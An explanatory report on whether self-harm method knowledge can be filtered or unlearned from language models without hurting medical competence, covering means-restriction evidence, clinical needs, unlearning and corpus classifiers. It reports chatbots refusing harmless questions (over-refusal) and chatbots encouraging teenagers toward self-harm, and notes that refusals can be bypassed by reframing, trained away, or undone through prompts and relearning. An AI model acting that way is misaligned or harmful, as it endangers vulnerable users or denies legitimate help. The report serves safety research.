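# Can knowledge of self-harm methods be filtered out of a language model without harming its medical competence?

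## What it means to remove self-harm method knowledge from a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. It learns to do this by predicting how the passages in an enormous collection of writing continue, and in the process it also learns many of the facts in that writing. The models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT have learned a great deal of medicine this way, including what overdoses, poisons and injuries do to the body. Some of that information could help a person harm themselves. Developers might want to remove this information and keep the rest of the medical knowledge, but it is not obvious that they can.

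Suppose that drug X becomes dangerous above 40 units a day. The prescribing leaflet gives that figure so that doctors stay below it, and a poisons handbook gives it so that emergency staff know which patients to treat. The figure also appears in a post written for people who want to die. If a developer deletes only the post from the training data, the model still learns the figure from the other two sources. Deleting all three means that a pharmacist who asks the model about drug X gets a worse answer.

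The post may also contain practical planning that no clinician needs, and a developer could delete that with little harm to the model's medical competence. The case for filtering depends largely on how much of the dangerous material also appears in ordinary medical text, which is an empirical question.

### Knowledge of methods, of medicine and of prevention, and the urge to encourage

Discussions of "self-harm content" in language models tend to conflate several kinds of knowledge. Method knowledge is information specific enough to help a person carry out self-harm or suicide. Clinical knowledge covers the same dangers for the purpose of treatment, such as what drug X does to the heart, which patients tolerate it badly, and how soon treatment has to start. Prevention knowledge concerns how to reduce deaths, such as by keeping dangerous things out of reach or reporting on suicide with care.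 It has to include some knowledge of the dangers, because a model that has never learned that drug X is dangerous cannot advise a family to lock it away.

The fourth is the model's tendency to encourage self-harm or go along with it, which is a propensity rather than knowledge. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, cites a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. These are self-reports and don't establish what the chatbots wrote, but encouragement of this kind requires no pharmacology. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, recount the deaths of two teenagers and criticise how the chatbots behaved. One discussed suicide at length with a 14-year-old without urging him to talk to his family or a professional, and another discouraged a 16-year-old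 from telling his parents.

Removing facts about self-harm methods would probably do little to stop a model from encouraging a desperate person to self-harm. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) compares removing dangerous knowledge with removing toxic language and treats them as separate technical problems, because models represent the two differently internally. The result applies here only by analogy, since toxic language is not the same as encouraging self-harm.

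### Where filtering, unlearning and refusal training act

*A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the development and use of a model into data preparation, pretraining, post-training and deployment. Developers first gather text, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts text from this corpus, and each round of predictions leads to slight adjustments in its weights, the many numbers that determine its output. The figure for drug X ends up spread across weights that also encode the rest of the model's knowledge of pharmacology, so nobody can simply look it up and delete it like a record in a table. In post-training, developers use much smaller sets of examples to teach the model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. In deployment, users get access to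 the finished model, usually inside an app with its own instructions and safety checks.

Pretraining filtering happens before any of this training begins. The developer removes selected text from the corpus, either whole documents or only the harmful tokens (words or pieces of words) within them, so the model is never trained on it. *DETER* (2026), a study of how to make such removal last, describes the filtering rule as a balance between reducing what the model learns about the target subject and preserving its performance on everything else.

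Unlearning changes the weights of a model that already has the knowledge so that the model no longer shows it. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) justifies this approach on the grounds that filtering a corpus is hard and retraining a model from scratch is too expensive. Most unlearning methods combine two objectives, one that lowers performance on the material to forget and one that maintains it on the material to keep. Unlearning may not fully remove the knowledge, which can return when somebody trains the model further, an effect researchers call relearning.

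Refusal training also happens during post-training, but it leaves the knowledge in the weights. Developers show the model examples of requests it should decline, and it learns to decline similar ones. It may then decline a frightened parent's harmless question because it resembles a dangerous one, an error called over-refusal.

Some protection lies outside the model. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 30 suicide-related questions to five widely used models in March 2026. They asked each question 100 times through the consumer app and 100 times through the application programming interface (API) that software developers use. On the questions that clinicians had rated most risky, the models gave a direct answer 24.8% of the time through the API and 4.6% of the time in the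 apps. A low rate of direct answers in an app therefore doesn't show whether the model lacks the knowledge, declines to share it, or has its answers blocked by a separate filter.

The forget set is the knowledge that an intervention is meant to remove, and the retain set is the knowledge it is meant to leave intact. Researchers also use these terms for the collections of text that represent that knowledge during training. The closest retained domain is the part of the retain set most like the forget set, where damage is likely to appear first. For self-harm methods, this domain is the medicine of overdose and poisoning, together with suicide prevention, and clinicians need some of the facts that a filter would target.

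To settle whether the removal harms medical competence, researchers would remove self-harm method knowledge from one copy of a model, leave another copy unchanged, and compare the two on questions from the closest retained domain. Repeated searches have found no published study that removes this knowledge and then measures medical competence.

In the nearest work, *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) make a model forget everything except chosen subjects, such as medicine and mathematics. They report that the model resists a wide range of harmful requests and can still follow varied instructions in those subjects. But because the method keeps medicine whole, it doesn't address the hard problem of removing some medical knowledge while keeping the rest. *DETER* instead targets medicine for removal, using it as a proxy domain, which is a safer or easier subject studied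 in place of the knowledge of real concern. Evidence on removing knowledge of self-harm methods has to come from proxies like this, and each proxy needs its own argument for why its results should apply to self-harm methods.

### Whom the removal is meant to stop

Whether an intervention works depends on who is asking. The largest group is probably people in crisis using an ordinary chat app. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users at the time, that was about 1.2 million people a week, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

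Such a person may ask once, and may never mention suicide. Zuromski and colleagues find that chatbots do noticeably worse when people disclose their risk indirectly, ambiguously or a little at a time. This is the best argument for removing the knowledge. Refusal training helps only if the model detects the danger in the question, whereas a model without the figure for drug X cannot give it to anyone, including a nurse.

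A determined user of the same app, by contrast, rewords the question, invents a reason for it or tries again the next day. Zuromski and colleagues report that chatbots generally refuse explicitly harmful requests but that researchers have got round the refusals by reframing the requests. Reframing is less likely to work if the model lacks the knowledge, unless the app can look the answer up on the web.

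Another possible user downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can obtain and train further. Refusal training offers little protection against this user, who can train the refusals away. Much of the technical literature addresses this case. *DETER*, for example, tests how well a model withstands later training on the subject that the researchers removed. The concern comes largely from weapons research and fits self-harm less well, because somebody who wants one figure about drug X has little reason to retrain a model to get it. A more plausible worry is that a developer will strip the refusals from an open-weight model and build it into a companion app, whose users may well include people in crisis.

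The best-known removal experiments concern hazardous biology, so the differences between weapons and self-harm matter here. A would-be weapons maker needs extensive knowledge as well as materials, equipment and practical skill, and lacking any of these may stop the project. Removing some of the knowledge from a model can therefore help even if the rest remains. The information that endangers a person in crisis may be a single sentence and may require no skill to use. The person may also be able to find it without a model. *Using the internet for suicide-related purposes* cites search studies that found technical information about methods to be highly accessible online. At most, removal prevents one very convenient source from supplying the information at a bad moment, and whether that saves lives is a question for public health.

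### Does restricting access reduce deaths?

The World Health Organization (WHO) *LIVE LIFE Initiative for Suicide Prevention* has four interventions, including limiting access to the means of suicide and working with the media on responsible reporting. The evidence for limiting access to physical means is much stronger than the evidence for working with the media.

*Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a systematic review, explains why restricting access to the means of suicide might save lives. Many suicide attempts are impulsive, and people often lose their resolve when the means they had in mind is unavailable. A restriction can prevent an attempt, delay it, or lead the person to a less lethal method, and each of these improves the chance of survival.

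Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, brought together 20 systematic reviews covering 179 separate studies from 32 countries. Most of the studies are observational and compare suicide in a population before and after a measure, or in places with and without it, so other changes over the same years can distort the result. Many report the effect as an incidence rate ratio, which is the rate after the measure divided by the rate before it, so a ratio of 0.09 means a fall of 91%.

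| Type of measure | Effect on the means restricted | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Physical barriers at particular sites | Deaths at the sites fell sharply: ratio 0.09 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.27) across 12 studies | One analysis found no significant rise at other sites, though its estimate was imprecise (1.46, interval 0.84 to 2.54); another review found a 44% rise at nearby sites |
| Smaller packs of a common medicine | Hospital admissions fell by 11% to 31% in five of six studies; findings on deaths were mixed | Little direct evidence |
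| Bans on certain highly toxic products | Deaths fell by 28% to 61% in the better studies | Overall suicide rates fell by 7% to 45% |
| Making a widely used product less toxic | Deaths fell in every country with a usable estimate: ratios from 0.03 to 0.82 | Deaths by other means rose in eight countries, fell in two and did not change in three |

Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews "critically low" in quality, usually because they lacked a preregistered protocol and a full account of the excluded studies. These faults are less serious than the rating suggests, and the better reviews reached similar conclusions. A more serious weakness is that the reviews of barriers draw repeatedly on the same few sites, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

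The standing objection to restricting a means of suicide is that people will use another, and the right-hand column of the table shows that some do. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012*, an analysis of police and hospital data, found that after the country restricted one group of products, deaths by another means rose, but by much less than deaths from the restricted products fell, and the overall suicide rate dropped markedly. A person who survives one crisis may also turn to another means later if its underlying causes go untreated. Researchers have not settled how much substitution to assume. *Methodologies Employed in Economic Evaluation of Suicide Prevention Interventions* describes three economic evaluations of such measures as estimating an effect. One assumed complete substitution, one a little and one none.

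Restricting information is different, and most of what researchers know about it comes from news coverage. *Preventing suicide* (2023), WHO's guide for journalists, advises against describing the method or naming the place. This advice rests partly on a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of studies, which found that suicides rose by an average of 13% in the month or two after sensational coverage of a celebrity's suicide. Suicides by the method portrayed rose by 30%. The meta-analysis covered 31 before-and-after studies with data from 1947 to 2016, according to *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*. According to WHO, the rise reflects additional deaths, rather than ones that would have happened soon anyway, because no matching dip follows it.

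The 30% figure is the closest thing to evidence that method information itself causes deaths, but it is not proof. Celebrity coverage also brings publicity and a person to identify with, and no study of this design can fully separate the effects of those from the effect of describing the method. Still, the excess in deaths by the same method suggests that the description matters. Newspaper coverage also differs from a chat because it describes a method to readers who didn't ask about one, while a chatbot user has usually raised the subject.

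There is less evidence that withholding the information saves lives. WHO cites Vienna, where suicides of the kind covered by new reporting guidelines fell by 75% after the guidelines were introduced, and the city's overall suicide rate fell by 20%. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) pooled evaluations of guidelines from 11 countries and regions. News items were 1.33 times as likely to leave out the method after guidelines appeared (95% interval 1.15 to 1.53, from 12 studies). Only three studies measured deaths, and their pooled ratio was 0.97 (interval 0.84 to 1.11), which is consistent with either a worthwhile benefit or none.

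The evidence on information that people seek out themselves comes mainly from case records. In *Online harms?*, Rodway, Tham and colleagues (2023) examined official investigations into 544 of the 595 suicides among people aged 10 to 19 in the UK between 2014 and 2016. In 68 cases, or 13%, the young person had searched online for information about methods. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers counted a search as absent when no record mentioned one. But the study had no comparison group of young people who searched and lived, and the researchers say the causal role of such online experience is unclear.

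The substitution objection would also apply to a filtered model, since a person who gets no answer from a chatbot can use a search engine. That takes far less effort than finding another physical means, so the large effects of barriers and bans are a poor guide to what filtering would achieve. Pack-size limits are a closer comparison, because a buyer can usually go to a second shop. Admissions still fell, so a small obstacle can sometimes matter. We don't know whether this is true of chatbots. Zuromski and colleagues found no research that follows young people over time to see how conversations with chatbots affect their suicide risk or their willingness to seek help.

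## Why clinicians need some of the same facts, and how their loss would be measured

If a developer removed a model's knowledge of overdose and poisoning, the model would be less useful to emergency doctors, pharmacists, poisons advisers, parents and public-health researchers. They don't all need the same facts. A parent may need only the maximum dose on the packet, while a poisons adviser needs to know how much of a drug a patient can swallow before treatment becomes necessary.

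### The work that depends on these facts

Emergency care and poisons advice need these facts most. Yong, Tung and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Emergency Toxicology*, list what a doctor must establish about a poisoned patient: the substance, the dose, when and how the patient took it, the formulation, and any existing illness. The doctor often has to decide quickly, because decontamination and antidotes work only within a narrow window. A model that has lost the toxic threshold for a drug can't distinguish a patient who may go home from one who needs urgent treatment.

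Such a model could also err by sending everyone to hospital. *Calling the Poison Center Could Prevent Many ER Visits For Young Kids*, from Rutgers University, describes a review of 348 emergency visits by children under six whose carers had not phoned a poison centre first. Using only what a carer could have said over the phone, toxicologists judged that 38% of the children definitely did not need to come and another 27% probably didn't. Poison centres can reassure such families only because their staff know which exposures are harmless, which requires knowing roughly where the danger starts.

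It is harder to show whether specialist knowledge saves lives. *Medical Toxicology Consultations and Mortality Among Patients With Poisonings in the PICU* covers 52,836 poisoned patients in children's intensive care units. In intensive care, 0.8% of the patients whose doctors consulted a toxicologist died, compared with 2.0% of the rest. But the patients whose doctors did not consult one included more trauma cases and more patients on ventilators, which may explain part of the gap.

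Current models already have much of this knowledge. *Comparative Accuracy of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Complex Toxic Exposures* (Brown, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on 25 rare or difficult poisoning cases. The models named the right diagnosis in 88% to 96% of cases, so the best and worst differed by only two cases. Some recommended unsupported treatments or gave specific doses that a doctor would have to check.

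When a patient is at risk of suicide, a doctor has to consider the danger of overdose when choosing a drug and deciding how much to supply at a time. Three drugs may suit the diagnosis equally well but differ greatly in how dangerous an overdose would be. A model that doesn't know these differences might recommend the most dangerous of the three.

Clinicians checking for drug interactions need to know which drugs are dangerous together, since each may be safe alone. A filter that removed text about dangerous combinations would also remove the warnings. Benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) already exist for these checks, such as *RxSafeBench* (2025), which tests medication safety in simulated consultations.

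Advising the public on doses requires less of this knowledge than clinicians need. The packet lists a maximum single dose, a waiting time between doses and a daily limit, and a careful filter could keep all three. A model that lost them would approve unsafe doses or reject safe ones.

Unfiltered models already make both mistakes. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents DoseBench, a set of 230 everyday questions about two common painkillers. Two annotators used the packet labels to mark 74 of the proposed doses as permitted, 114 as prohibited and 42 as impossible to judge without more information. Eight models answered each question five times, and the researchers scored each model's most common answer. Accuracy ranged from 44.8% to 62.2%, while answering "no" to every question would have scored 49.6%. The models approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the prohibited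 doses. Several of the models are small or old, but GPT-5.6-terra, the most recent OpenAI model tested, scored only 54.8%.

In suicide risk assessment, a clinician asks about intentions, plans, earlier attempts and what the person has within reach. Some knowledge of methods helps the clinician recognise a plan when a patient describes it in everyday words. This knowledge can't settle the risk on its own, since someone with a harmless plan may still fully intend to die. A model without knowledge of methods might treat a question about a particular drug as idle curiosity. Removing that knowledge could therefore make a model worse at recognising the indirect disclosures that chatbots already handle badly, though nobody seems to have tested this.

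The facts alone do not make a model good at this work. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review, finds that chatbots broadly agree with clinical benchmarks when the risk is very low or very high but fail at the levels in between. In one study it covers, GPT-4o recommended hospitalization for every veteran described to it, however acute the risk. The models in these studies are old, and their failure looks more like poor judgement than gaps in their knowledge of pharmacology.

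Counselling on access to means is usually a conversation with a family about what to lock away or return to the pharmacy. It requires a rough ranking of the dangers in an ordinary home, but no figures. A model without that ranking could only tell the family to remove "anything dangerous", and they might miss a product that looks harmless.

Finally, epidemiologists need to know how often each kind of poisoning occurs, who is affected and how many die. Supervía (2026) reports that Spanish emergency departments discharged 79.7% of poisoned patients directly and that 0.4% died. Researchers also watch for new dangers. Yong and colleagues describe a team that analysed 30,203 social media posts for trends in drug misuse. A model that did not recognise the substances would misclassify such posts and could miss the start of a rise in misuse.

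### Can the harmful use be removed without the clinical one?

The overlap suggests an argument against removing the knowledge at all:

1. Safe care requires knowledge of which exposures are dangerous.
2. A model that can state this to a clinician can also state it to somebody who wants it for another purpose.
3. Removing the knowledge thoroughly enough to prevent the harmful use therefore removes the clinical use too.

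The second premise is true of a model's weights, which contain no rule about who may learn the figure for drug X. A deployed assistant can do better by considering the rest of the conversation, or the fact that a hospital has verified its users. But this only controls access to knowledge the model still has, and the argument is about removing that knowledge.

Clinicians need some knowledge of self-harm methods, but they rarely need practical instructions. A doctor treating an overdose needs to know what the patient took and when, but doesn't need to have read instructions for overdosing. Exceptions include staff who check psychiatric wards for hazards and pathologists who investigate deaths, but they have specialist guidance and little reason to rely on a general chatbot.

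Encouragement to self-harm has no clinical use either, except that a clinician or moderator might want a model to recognise it in messages a patient has received. A model that had never seen any examples might do this badly.

Comparisons of methods are harder to filter. Researchers compare death rates to decide which means a government should restrict, and a doctor choosing among three drugs makes a similar comparison on a small scale. Neither needs a comparison written for someone choosing how to die, but the underlying facts overlap. If a developer deleted such comparisons, a model might still be able to reconstruct much of the ranking from the research.

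Clinicians therefore need a core of these facts, mainly treatment thresholds, dangerous combinations and relative toxicity. They do not need encouragement to self-harm or most practical instruction, which a developer could remove with little harm to the model's medical competence if a classifier could reliably identify them. Removing this material might protect people in crisis if planning advice does most of the harm, but it would miss the most dangerous information if a single figure is enough to endanger someone. There seems to be no direct evidence on which is true, and the answer probably varies by method.

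Not every task needs the whole core. Dosing advice to the public doesn't require treatment thresholds, and counselling a family requires only a rough ranking. Filtering conflicts most with medical competence in emergency care and poisons advice, but professionals in those fields have reference databases and can phone specialists. A developer might therefore accept some loss there in a general chatbot. However, a parent who asks that chatbot about a swallowed tablet has no such database, and would depend on the chatbot to refer them to a poison centre.

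### Working out a fact that is missing

A model may be able to reconstruct a fact after a developer has removed every statement of it from the training corpus. Suppose the corpus no longer says that drug X becomes dangerous above 40 units a day. If a leaflet gives the usual dose as 10 units, and a textbook says that toxicity begins at about four times the usual dose, a model that has learned both can calculate the threshold.

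Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models can draw such conclusions from training data alone. In one experiment they further trained GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five places labelled only with numbers. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from the unknown place, so no single example was enough to identify it. Afterwards the model often correctly answered questions about which country or city a label stood for and what people eat there, although the training text contained none of this and the questions included no distances.

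The researchers also found the ability unreliable. In another experiment, GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the mathematical functions, though GPT-4 did better on every task where they compared the two. The model also saw about 5,000 examples for each unknown place, and a filtered medical corpus is likely to contain far less concentrated evidence about one threshold. But these are old models answering without written reasoning, and a current model that reasons step by step could combine two facts about drug X more easily.

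A model can sometimes deduce an unlearned fact from facts it still knows. If it forgets that Anna is Ben's mother but still knows that Carl is Ben's father and Anna's husband, it can deduce the forgotten fact under the rules that Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) use in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. The obvious response is to remove the supporting facts too, which they call deep unlearning. A target fact k is deeply unlearned only if the remaining facts don't imply it. Formally, k must not be in Ω(K∖U, R), where K is the set of facts the model knows, U is the set that unlearning removes, R is the set of rules for drawing conclusions, and Ω(K∖U, R) is everything that the remaining facts imply under those rules.

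Researchers taught four models 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, then tried four unlearning methods. The methods could remove a single target fact without much damage. When they also had to prevent the model from deducing that fact from others, they either failed or removed more than 20% of the unrelated facts. For over half of the family facts, however, the researchers found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts whose removal would prevent the deduction.

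*Making LLMs Truly Forget*, a later paper by Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), uses that freedom to limit the damage. The researchers chose 100 facts about Harry Potter characters for each of two recent open-weight models. They removed the target facts alone, the targets with all the supporting facts they could find, or the targets with a "minimum cut". The minimum cut is the set of facts with the lowest summed model confidence whose removal breaks every chain of supporting facts they found.

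The table gives the results for one of the five unlearning methods tested, which penalises the unwanted answers while continuing to train the model on material it should keep. The chain score runs from 0, when the supporting chains are as strong as before, to 1, when all of them are broken. A chain's strength is determined by the fact in it that the model holds with least confidence. Neighbouring facts are those within three links of a target but outside its supporting chains. The general exam is MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

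| Model and facts removed | Chain score | Neighbouring answers unchanged | General exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, before removal | 0 | 100% | 81.8% |
| Targets only | 0.555 | 94.8% | 81.6% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.883 | 89.1% | 81.6% |
| Gemma4-31B, before removal | 0 | 100% | 76.0% |
| Targets only | 0.387 | 92.6% | 76.2% |
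| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.999 | 19.6% | 74.8% |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.583 | 84.4% | 75.8% |

The minimum cut worked well on Qwen but much less well on Gemma, where many of the chains remained. It also became less effective as the list of targets grew. On Qwen, the average chain score across the five methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

Family trees may exaggerate the problem for medicine, because two children of the same father are always siblings, whereas a threshold for drug X seldom follows so strictly from other facts. But the measure of lost knowledge would need to change before anyone used it on medical facts. If a model is unsure about a rare antidote, removing that fact counts as a small loss under this measure, even though it may be the one that saves a patient.

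Removed knowledge can also come back through the prompt. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that knows a tiger as a big, striped cat and a zebra as a big, striped animal that gallops. If a developer removes the concept of a tiger, a user can describe one in the prompt and the model can reason about it again. Removing "striped" would prevent this, but the model would then understand zebras less well. A user could also describe a tiger to a model that had never learned about them, so better unlearning can't solve the problem. The researchers conclude that developers would still have to filter the model's inputs and outputs.

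This is an argument rather than an experiment, and it applies to some self-harm cases more than others. A person who can type in the figure for drug X already has it. The risk is greater when the chatbot can search the web, since a search may add the missing fact to the prompt without the user supplying it. But a hospital could restore the figure the same way, by giving a filtered model the hospital's own prescribing reference.

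DoseBench gives a rough idea of how well supplying facts in the prompt might work, although no knowledge had been removed from its models. When Kousar and colleagues added the label facts, accuracy rose for all eight models, but the median gain was only 3.7 percentage points and the best score was 67.0%. Six of the eight became worse at noticing that a question lacked necessary information.

### Why an average exam score can hide the loss

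Suppose a medical exam has 1,000 questions, 20 of them about poisoning. Before filtering, a model answers 18 of those 20 (90%) correctly. Filtering destroys the relevant knowledge, so the model does no better than guessing among four options and gets 5 (25%) right. The loss of 13 correct answers lowers its overall score by 1.3 percentage points.

A developer could easily dismiss a change of that size. For a model that scores about 90%, the standard error on a 1,000-question exam is nearly one point, because the score depends on which questions were chosen. Comparing two copies of the model on the same questions reduces this noise, but an overall score still doesn't show where the errors are.

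Wang and colleagues found the same thing in practice. After they removed all the supporting facts from Qwen, its answers to nearly four in ten neighbouring questions changed, but its general exam score rose slightly. The exam contained too little about the relevant characters for the score to reflect the damage.

The best-known medical benchmarks have a similar limitation. Kousar and colleagues describe MedQA and MedMCQA as sets of professional exam questions, and HealthBench as a benchmark that scores open-ended health conversations against criteria written by physicians. All three are broad by design. A filtered model might also do reasonably well in a HealthBench conversation about poisoning by telling the user to call for help, which is good advice but requires no knowledge of drug X.

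Testing only the poisoning questions in an exam helps, but an exam may contain few of them. Nogué-Xarau, Ríos-Guillermo and Amigó-Tadin (2026), in *Toxicology questions in Spanish medical licensing exams (MIR)*, used 44 questions from the exams of 2019 to 2023, or about nine a year. Seven chatbots got a median of 41 right, against 32 for a group of clinical toxicologists. Such a test would clearly show a fall to guessing, but not smaller losses. By the standard formula for comparing two independent proportions, a test needs about 200 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%, and almost 700 for a fall from 90% to 85%.

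Exam questions also tend to contain everything needed to answer them, which real enquiries often don't. In Rutgers' *Even AI Knows Its Limits*, Bruce Ruck, who manages the New Jersey Poison Control Center, explains that the most important information often emerges only when staff ask a caller follow-up questions. A targeted test would therefore mix factual recall with cases in which the model has to notice what is missing. It might contain questions like these:

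| Part of the test | Invented example | Error that would reveal damage |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment thresholds | An adult has taken 55 units of drug X. Does she need hospital care? | Sending home a patient who needs treatment |
| Harmless exposures | A toddler has licked a tablet of drug Z. What should we do? | Sending every child to hospital |
| Prescribing | Which of these three drugs is safest for a patient who has recently attempted suicide? | Choosing by diagnosis alone |
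| Interactions | Can a patient who takes drug X start drug Y? | Missing a dangerous combination |
| Missing information | I took some drug X earlier. Can I take more? | Answering without asking how much and when |
| Access to means | What should we lock away before our son comes home from hospital? | Overlooking a dangerous product |
| Ordinary pharmacology | What is drug X for, and who should avoid it? | Losing facts well outside the intended target |

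A single accuracy figure would still not show how often a model makes dangerous errors. On DoseBench, two models scored 53.0% and 54.3% overall, but one approved 14.0% of the prohibited doses and the other 48.2%. A low rate of dangerous approvals can also mislead, because a model can achieve it by being too cautious. When Kousar and colleagues added a checklist to the prompt, GPT-5.4-mini stopped approving prohibited doses, but its accuracy fell to 30.9%, less than it would have scored by approving everything. Researchers would need to report dangerous approvals, needless alarms and refusals separately.

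Unfiltered models already make many of these errors, so only the gap between the filtered and unfiltered copies would count as damage. Testing each copy with and without a reference sheet in the prompt would help to identify the cause. If the gap closes when both copies have the sheet, the filtered one was probably missing facts. If the gap remains, the filtering has probably also damaged the model's ability to use them.

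## What studies of training corpora show about separating harmful from medical text

A developer who wants to delete practical instructions for self-harm but keep medical text has to tell the two apart across billions of web pages. No one seems to have published a study that labels a training corpus specifically for knowledge of self-harm methods. But researchers have labelled web text for broader kinds of harm, and one team gave self-harm its own category.

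### Pages that discuss self-harm and pages that promote it

Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, sort web pages by the writer's apparent intent. They call a page "topical" if it discusses a harm neutrally, as news reports and clinical advice do, "toxic" if it promotes the harm or helps someone carry it out, and "safe" if it does neither. They label each page separately for five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm such as health misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. For self-inflicted harm, topical pages include recovery programmes and clinical guidelines for eating disorders, while toxic pages romanticise suicide methods, promote anorexia or give instructions for substance abuse.

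This category doesn't match knowledge of self-harm methods very well. Extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts account for 91% of its toxic content, and a page by someone who describes wanting to die may contain no information about methods. A prescribing guide is classed as topical, yet it may give the dose at which drug X becomes dangerous. Sorting by intent therefore protects medical text well, but it would leave that dose in the corpus.

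To test automatic labelling, the researchers took a million random pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They used GPT-4o with a deliberately broad prompt to pick out about 50,000 pages that might involve one of the harms. Two experts then labelled 491 pages, chosen to cover every harm and some unrelated subjects. Before discussing their differences, the experts agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For self-harm, the set contained 38 topical pages and only 12 toxic ones.

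The researchers wrote a second prompt, with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, to assign the labels. Running a large model on every page of a corpus takes a lot of compute, so they used the prompt's labels to train HarmFormer, a small classifier with 149 million weights. In the table, precision is the share of flagged pages that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic pages that the classifier flags. Perspective API is an older toxicity classifier from Google.

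| Classifier | Labels it had to match | Self-harm: precision / recall | All harms: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the prompt | Experts' | 0.59 / 0.83 | 0.87 / 0.79 |
| HarmFormer | The prompt's | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.88 / 0.81 |
| Perspective API | Experts' | Not reported | 0.80 / 0.51 |

The self-harm figures imply that the prompt found 10 of the 12 toxic pages and wrongly flagged about 7 others. The 95% interval for its recall is roughly 55% to 95%. The researchers also refined the prompt to do well on this set, so it may do worse on new pages. HarmFormer's score looks better only because the prompt labeled its test pages, so a classifier that copied all of the prompt's mistakes would have scored a perfect 1.

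The prompt's recall also depended heavily on the model that ran it. Across all harms, it fell from 0.79 to 0.55 with Gemini 2 Flash and to 0.03 with a small version of DeepSeek's R1. A current model would probably do much better than any of these, but a developer would still have to check it against human labels for self-harm, and 12 pages are too few for that.

### How much self-harm text the corpora contain

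Mendu and colleagues ran their prompt on 3 million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. C4 and FineWeb are cleaned selections from Common Crawl that developers use for pretraining.

| Corpus | Self-harm, toxic | Self-harm, topical | All harms, toxic | All harms, topical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.9% | 0.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 1.6% | 1.3% | 3.9% | 10.6% |

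Topical and toxic self-harm pages both make up a larger share of FineWeb than of the raw archive. The researchers attribute the increase in topical pages to FineWeb's quality filters, which discard shopping sites and so leave proportionally more news and health pages. Toxic pages about dieting or despair may also pass these filters, since many are presumably readable prose.

The estimated shares of toxic pages are probably too high. The prompt wrongly flagged seven of the 479 test pages that weren't toxic for self-harm, a rate of about 1.5%. The test set was full of difficult pages, so the false-alarm rate on the web as a whole should be much lower. But a rate of only 0.4% would account for every toxic self-harm page that the prompt found in C4.

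### How filters decide about a clinical page

A hospital guideline on treating patients who have taken an overdose of drug X might describe the symptoms, give the dose above which a patient needs the antidote, and end with advice on preventing another attempt.

The simplest filter removes any page that contains a word on a list. It ignores context, so a list that included terms for suicide or overdose would remove the guideline and most prevention material. It would also miss forum posts that used slang or deliberate misspellings. Some filters check only the web address. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes one that dropped 4.6 million blocked domains and scored other addresses by the listed words in them. Such a filter could remove a prevention charity's whole site because of a word in its address. Word lists are still in use. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes using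 them to remove profanity from the training data of a German model for phones.

A small classifier converts a page's text into numbers, combines them into a score using weights learned from labelled examples, and removes the page if the score passes a threshold. The fastest kind, such as fastText, roughly averages the contributions of individual words and short phrases, so the guideline would score high if it shared enough vocabulary with the harmful examples. Classifiers like HarmFormer use context and can learn that describing a patient's overdose differs from recommending one. However, HarmFormer reads at most 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, so it could miss a dangerous passage late in a long document. With Perspective API, the researchers split each page into chunks and used the highest chunk's score, so one alarming paragraph can cause a whole textbook to be removed.

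Developers trained several common classifiers on abusive online comments, so these classifiers may miss a calm, friendly explanation of a self-harm method.

An audit of one small classifier found a very high rate of false alarms. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used a classifier that scores pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (severely harmful), then had Claude Opus 4.6 re-score 975 of the pages that got a 5. Claude confirmed 2.7% of them and rated 61% benign. Typical false alarms included safety data sheets, which list the hazards of chemicals and what to do after exposure. Poisons advisers rely on similar text. The false alarms mattered little to the researchers, who mainly wanted to choose pages for moral commentary, but a developer who deleted the same pages would lose useful medical text. The researchers didn't re-score any pages below 3, so it is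 unknown how much harmful text the classifier missed.

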